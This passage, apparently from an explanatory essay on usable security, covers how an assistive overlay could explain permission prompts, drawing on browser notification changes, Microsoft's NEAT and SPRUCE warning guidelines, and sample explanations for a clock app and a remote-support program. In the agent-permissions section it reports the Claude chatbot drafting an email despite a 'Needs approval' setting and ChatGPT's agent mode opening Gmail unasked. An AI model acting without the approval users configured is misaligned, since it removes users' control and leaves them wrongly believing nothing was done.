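According to Android Authority's *Here's how Chrome is quietly tackling annoying website notification spam* (2026), Chrome can now revoke notification access from websites that the user hasn't visited recently or that send suspicious messages. Google also announced in July 2026 that Chrome 155 would replace the prominent notification prompt on Android with a smaller one that doesn't stop people browsing.

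An overlay can't change how a browser displays a prompt, but it can avoid making the prompt more prominent. If a user has asked how to play a video and the website asks to send notifications, the overlay could point to the play button and add "You can ignore this request." This works because the user loses almost nothing by refusing. The clock app's request is for the same permission, but ignoring it could mean a silent alarm. So the overlay's maker shouldn't decide which prompts to play down based on permission type alone.

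### Showing users when the overlay has stayed silent

If an overlay explains only some prompts, users need to know that. Otherwise, they may assume that a request without an explanation is safe.

AI agents already have this problem. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode, and OpenAI's Codex. The agents tended either to prompt users often or to rely on automatic review that users could barely see or control.

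ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action that a permission covered, and they couldn't approve actions in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser it operates, and it opened Gmail without asking. Codex had a clearly labelled switch for automatic review, which was off by default. But the switch applied to every tool in a session, so users couldn't choose automatic review for reading files and personal approval for sending messages.

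The most worrying case for an overlay designer is the Claude chatbot, which once created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. Someone who had chosen that setting would reasonably have assumed that nothing had been done if no prompt appeared. This behaviour may have changed since.

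Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems, mostly from academic research. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. The commercial agents generally did better on this, although Claude Cowork did not let users withdraw its access to a folder within an existing session.

An overlay could avoid hidden decisions with two simple additions. It could show a small "What does this allow?" link at every permission prompt, including those it doesn't explain automatically. Its settings could also list which permissions it always explains and let the user add to the list. Users could ignore both and still get the automatic explanations.

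### What Microsoft's warning guidelines recommend

Microsoft's usable-security team wrote 24 pages of advice on security warnings, containing 68 items, and found that the company's engineers had no time to read it. *Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings* (Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack, 2011) describes how the team reduced the advice to the acronym NEAT. A warning should be Necessary, Explained, Actionable and Tested.

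A warning is necessary only if the software can't safely handle the matter itself or put it off. It is actionable only if the user can realistically take steps that lead to the right decision, whether or not an attack is under way. The microphone request is actionable because the user can safely try refusing it, but a warning that the clock app "may be recording conversations" is not.

A second acronym, SPRUCE, covers what the explanation should contain:

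- Source: which program raised the question, and which file or website it concerns
- Process: the steps the user can take to decide well
- Risk: what could happen if the user gets the decision wrong
- Unique knowledge: what the user knows that the software doesn't
- Choices: the options, what each one will do, and a recommendation, usually of the safer option
- Evidence: facts that should affect the decision, such as a program's publisher

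Most of this applies to overlays. Unique knowledge is especially useful, because the user knows whether a stranger is on the phone and the overlay usually lacks that information. The advice to recommend the safer option is harder to apply. "Deny" is safer for the clock app's microphone request, but for its notifications request, the safer answer depends on whether the user is more worried about interruptions or oversleeping.

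Overlays need to tell people how to undo the decision and what information the software lacks, though SPRUCE doesn't specifically call for either. People may reasonably try a permission that they can withdraw, provided they know what withdrawing it won't recover. Hossain and colleagues make it a design principle to show missing evidence as missing.

An overlay's explanation should therefore answer six questions. The table lists the answers for the clock app and for a remote-support program that needs accessibility access on a Mac.

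| Question | Clock app, microphone | Remote-support program, accessibility access |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | The clock app | The program, and perhaps a person who wants to connect through it |
| What would they gain? | Use of the microphone until the user turns access off | The ability to read other programs' windows and to click and type in them |
| Does the task need it? | No | Only if a helper has to control the Mac |
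| What does refusal cost? | Stopping alarms by voice | Remote control by the helper |
| How can the user undo it? | A switch in the settings, which won't retrieve recordings | A switch in the settings, which won't recover money or files |
| What is unknown? | Whether the app would record anything else | Who will connect |

### Two sample explanations

An overlay could put this beside the microphone prompt, with neither button marked:

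> Your alarm will ring without microphone access. "Allow" lets the clock app use your microphone until you turn access off in Settings. The developer says this is for stopping alarms by voice. You can also stop them by tapping. I can't see whether the app would record anything else.

Most adults could read these 48 words in about 12 seconds. The most useful fact comes first because many people will read only one line. The text leaves out the warning that turning the permission off won't retrieve recordings, which matters less here than it would for a stranger's program. Someone who wants more detail can ask.

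The first sentence depends on knowing how the app behaves after a refusal. If the overlay has no reliable source for that, it should suggest a test instead: "Most clock apps ring without this. To check, press 'Deny' and set an alarm for one minute from now."

Accessibility access justifies a longer explanation, because the harm can be much greater and the request is rare. The overlay should show it before taking the user to the switch:

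> Did someone phone you and ask you to turn this on? If so, hang up and call their organisation on a number you already have. This switch lets the remote-support program, and anyone who connects through it, click, type and read other windows on your Mac. A helper needs it to control your Mac, but doesn't need it just to see your screen. You can switch it off later, but that won't bring back money or files. I can't tell who will connect.

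The question about the phone call comes first because only the user knows the answer, and because a frightened person may stop reading after a sentence or two. Ringing back is also sensible when the helper is honest. If the company's real IT department is calling, the employee loses only a few minutes.

Below the text, the overlay could offer two buttons of the same size and colour, "Show me the switch" and "Leave it off". Pressing the first wouldn't prove that the user understood the explanation, and a determined caller could persuade someone to press it. But the user would at least have to choose the permission before the overlay pointed to the switch.

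A disabled person who uses the same program every day would soon find this explanation annoying. They should be able to turn it off for that program after reading it once, but the overlay should still show it for any other program that needs accessibility access.
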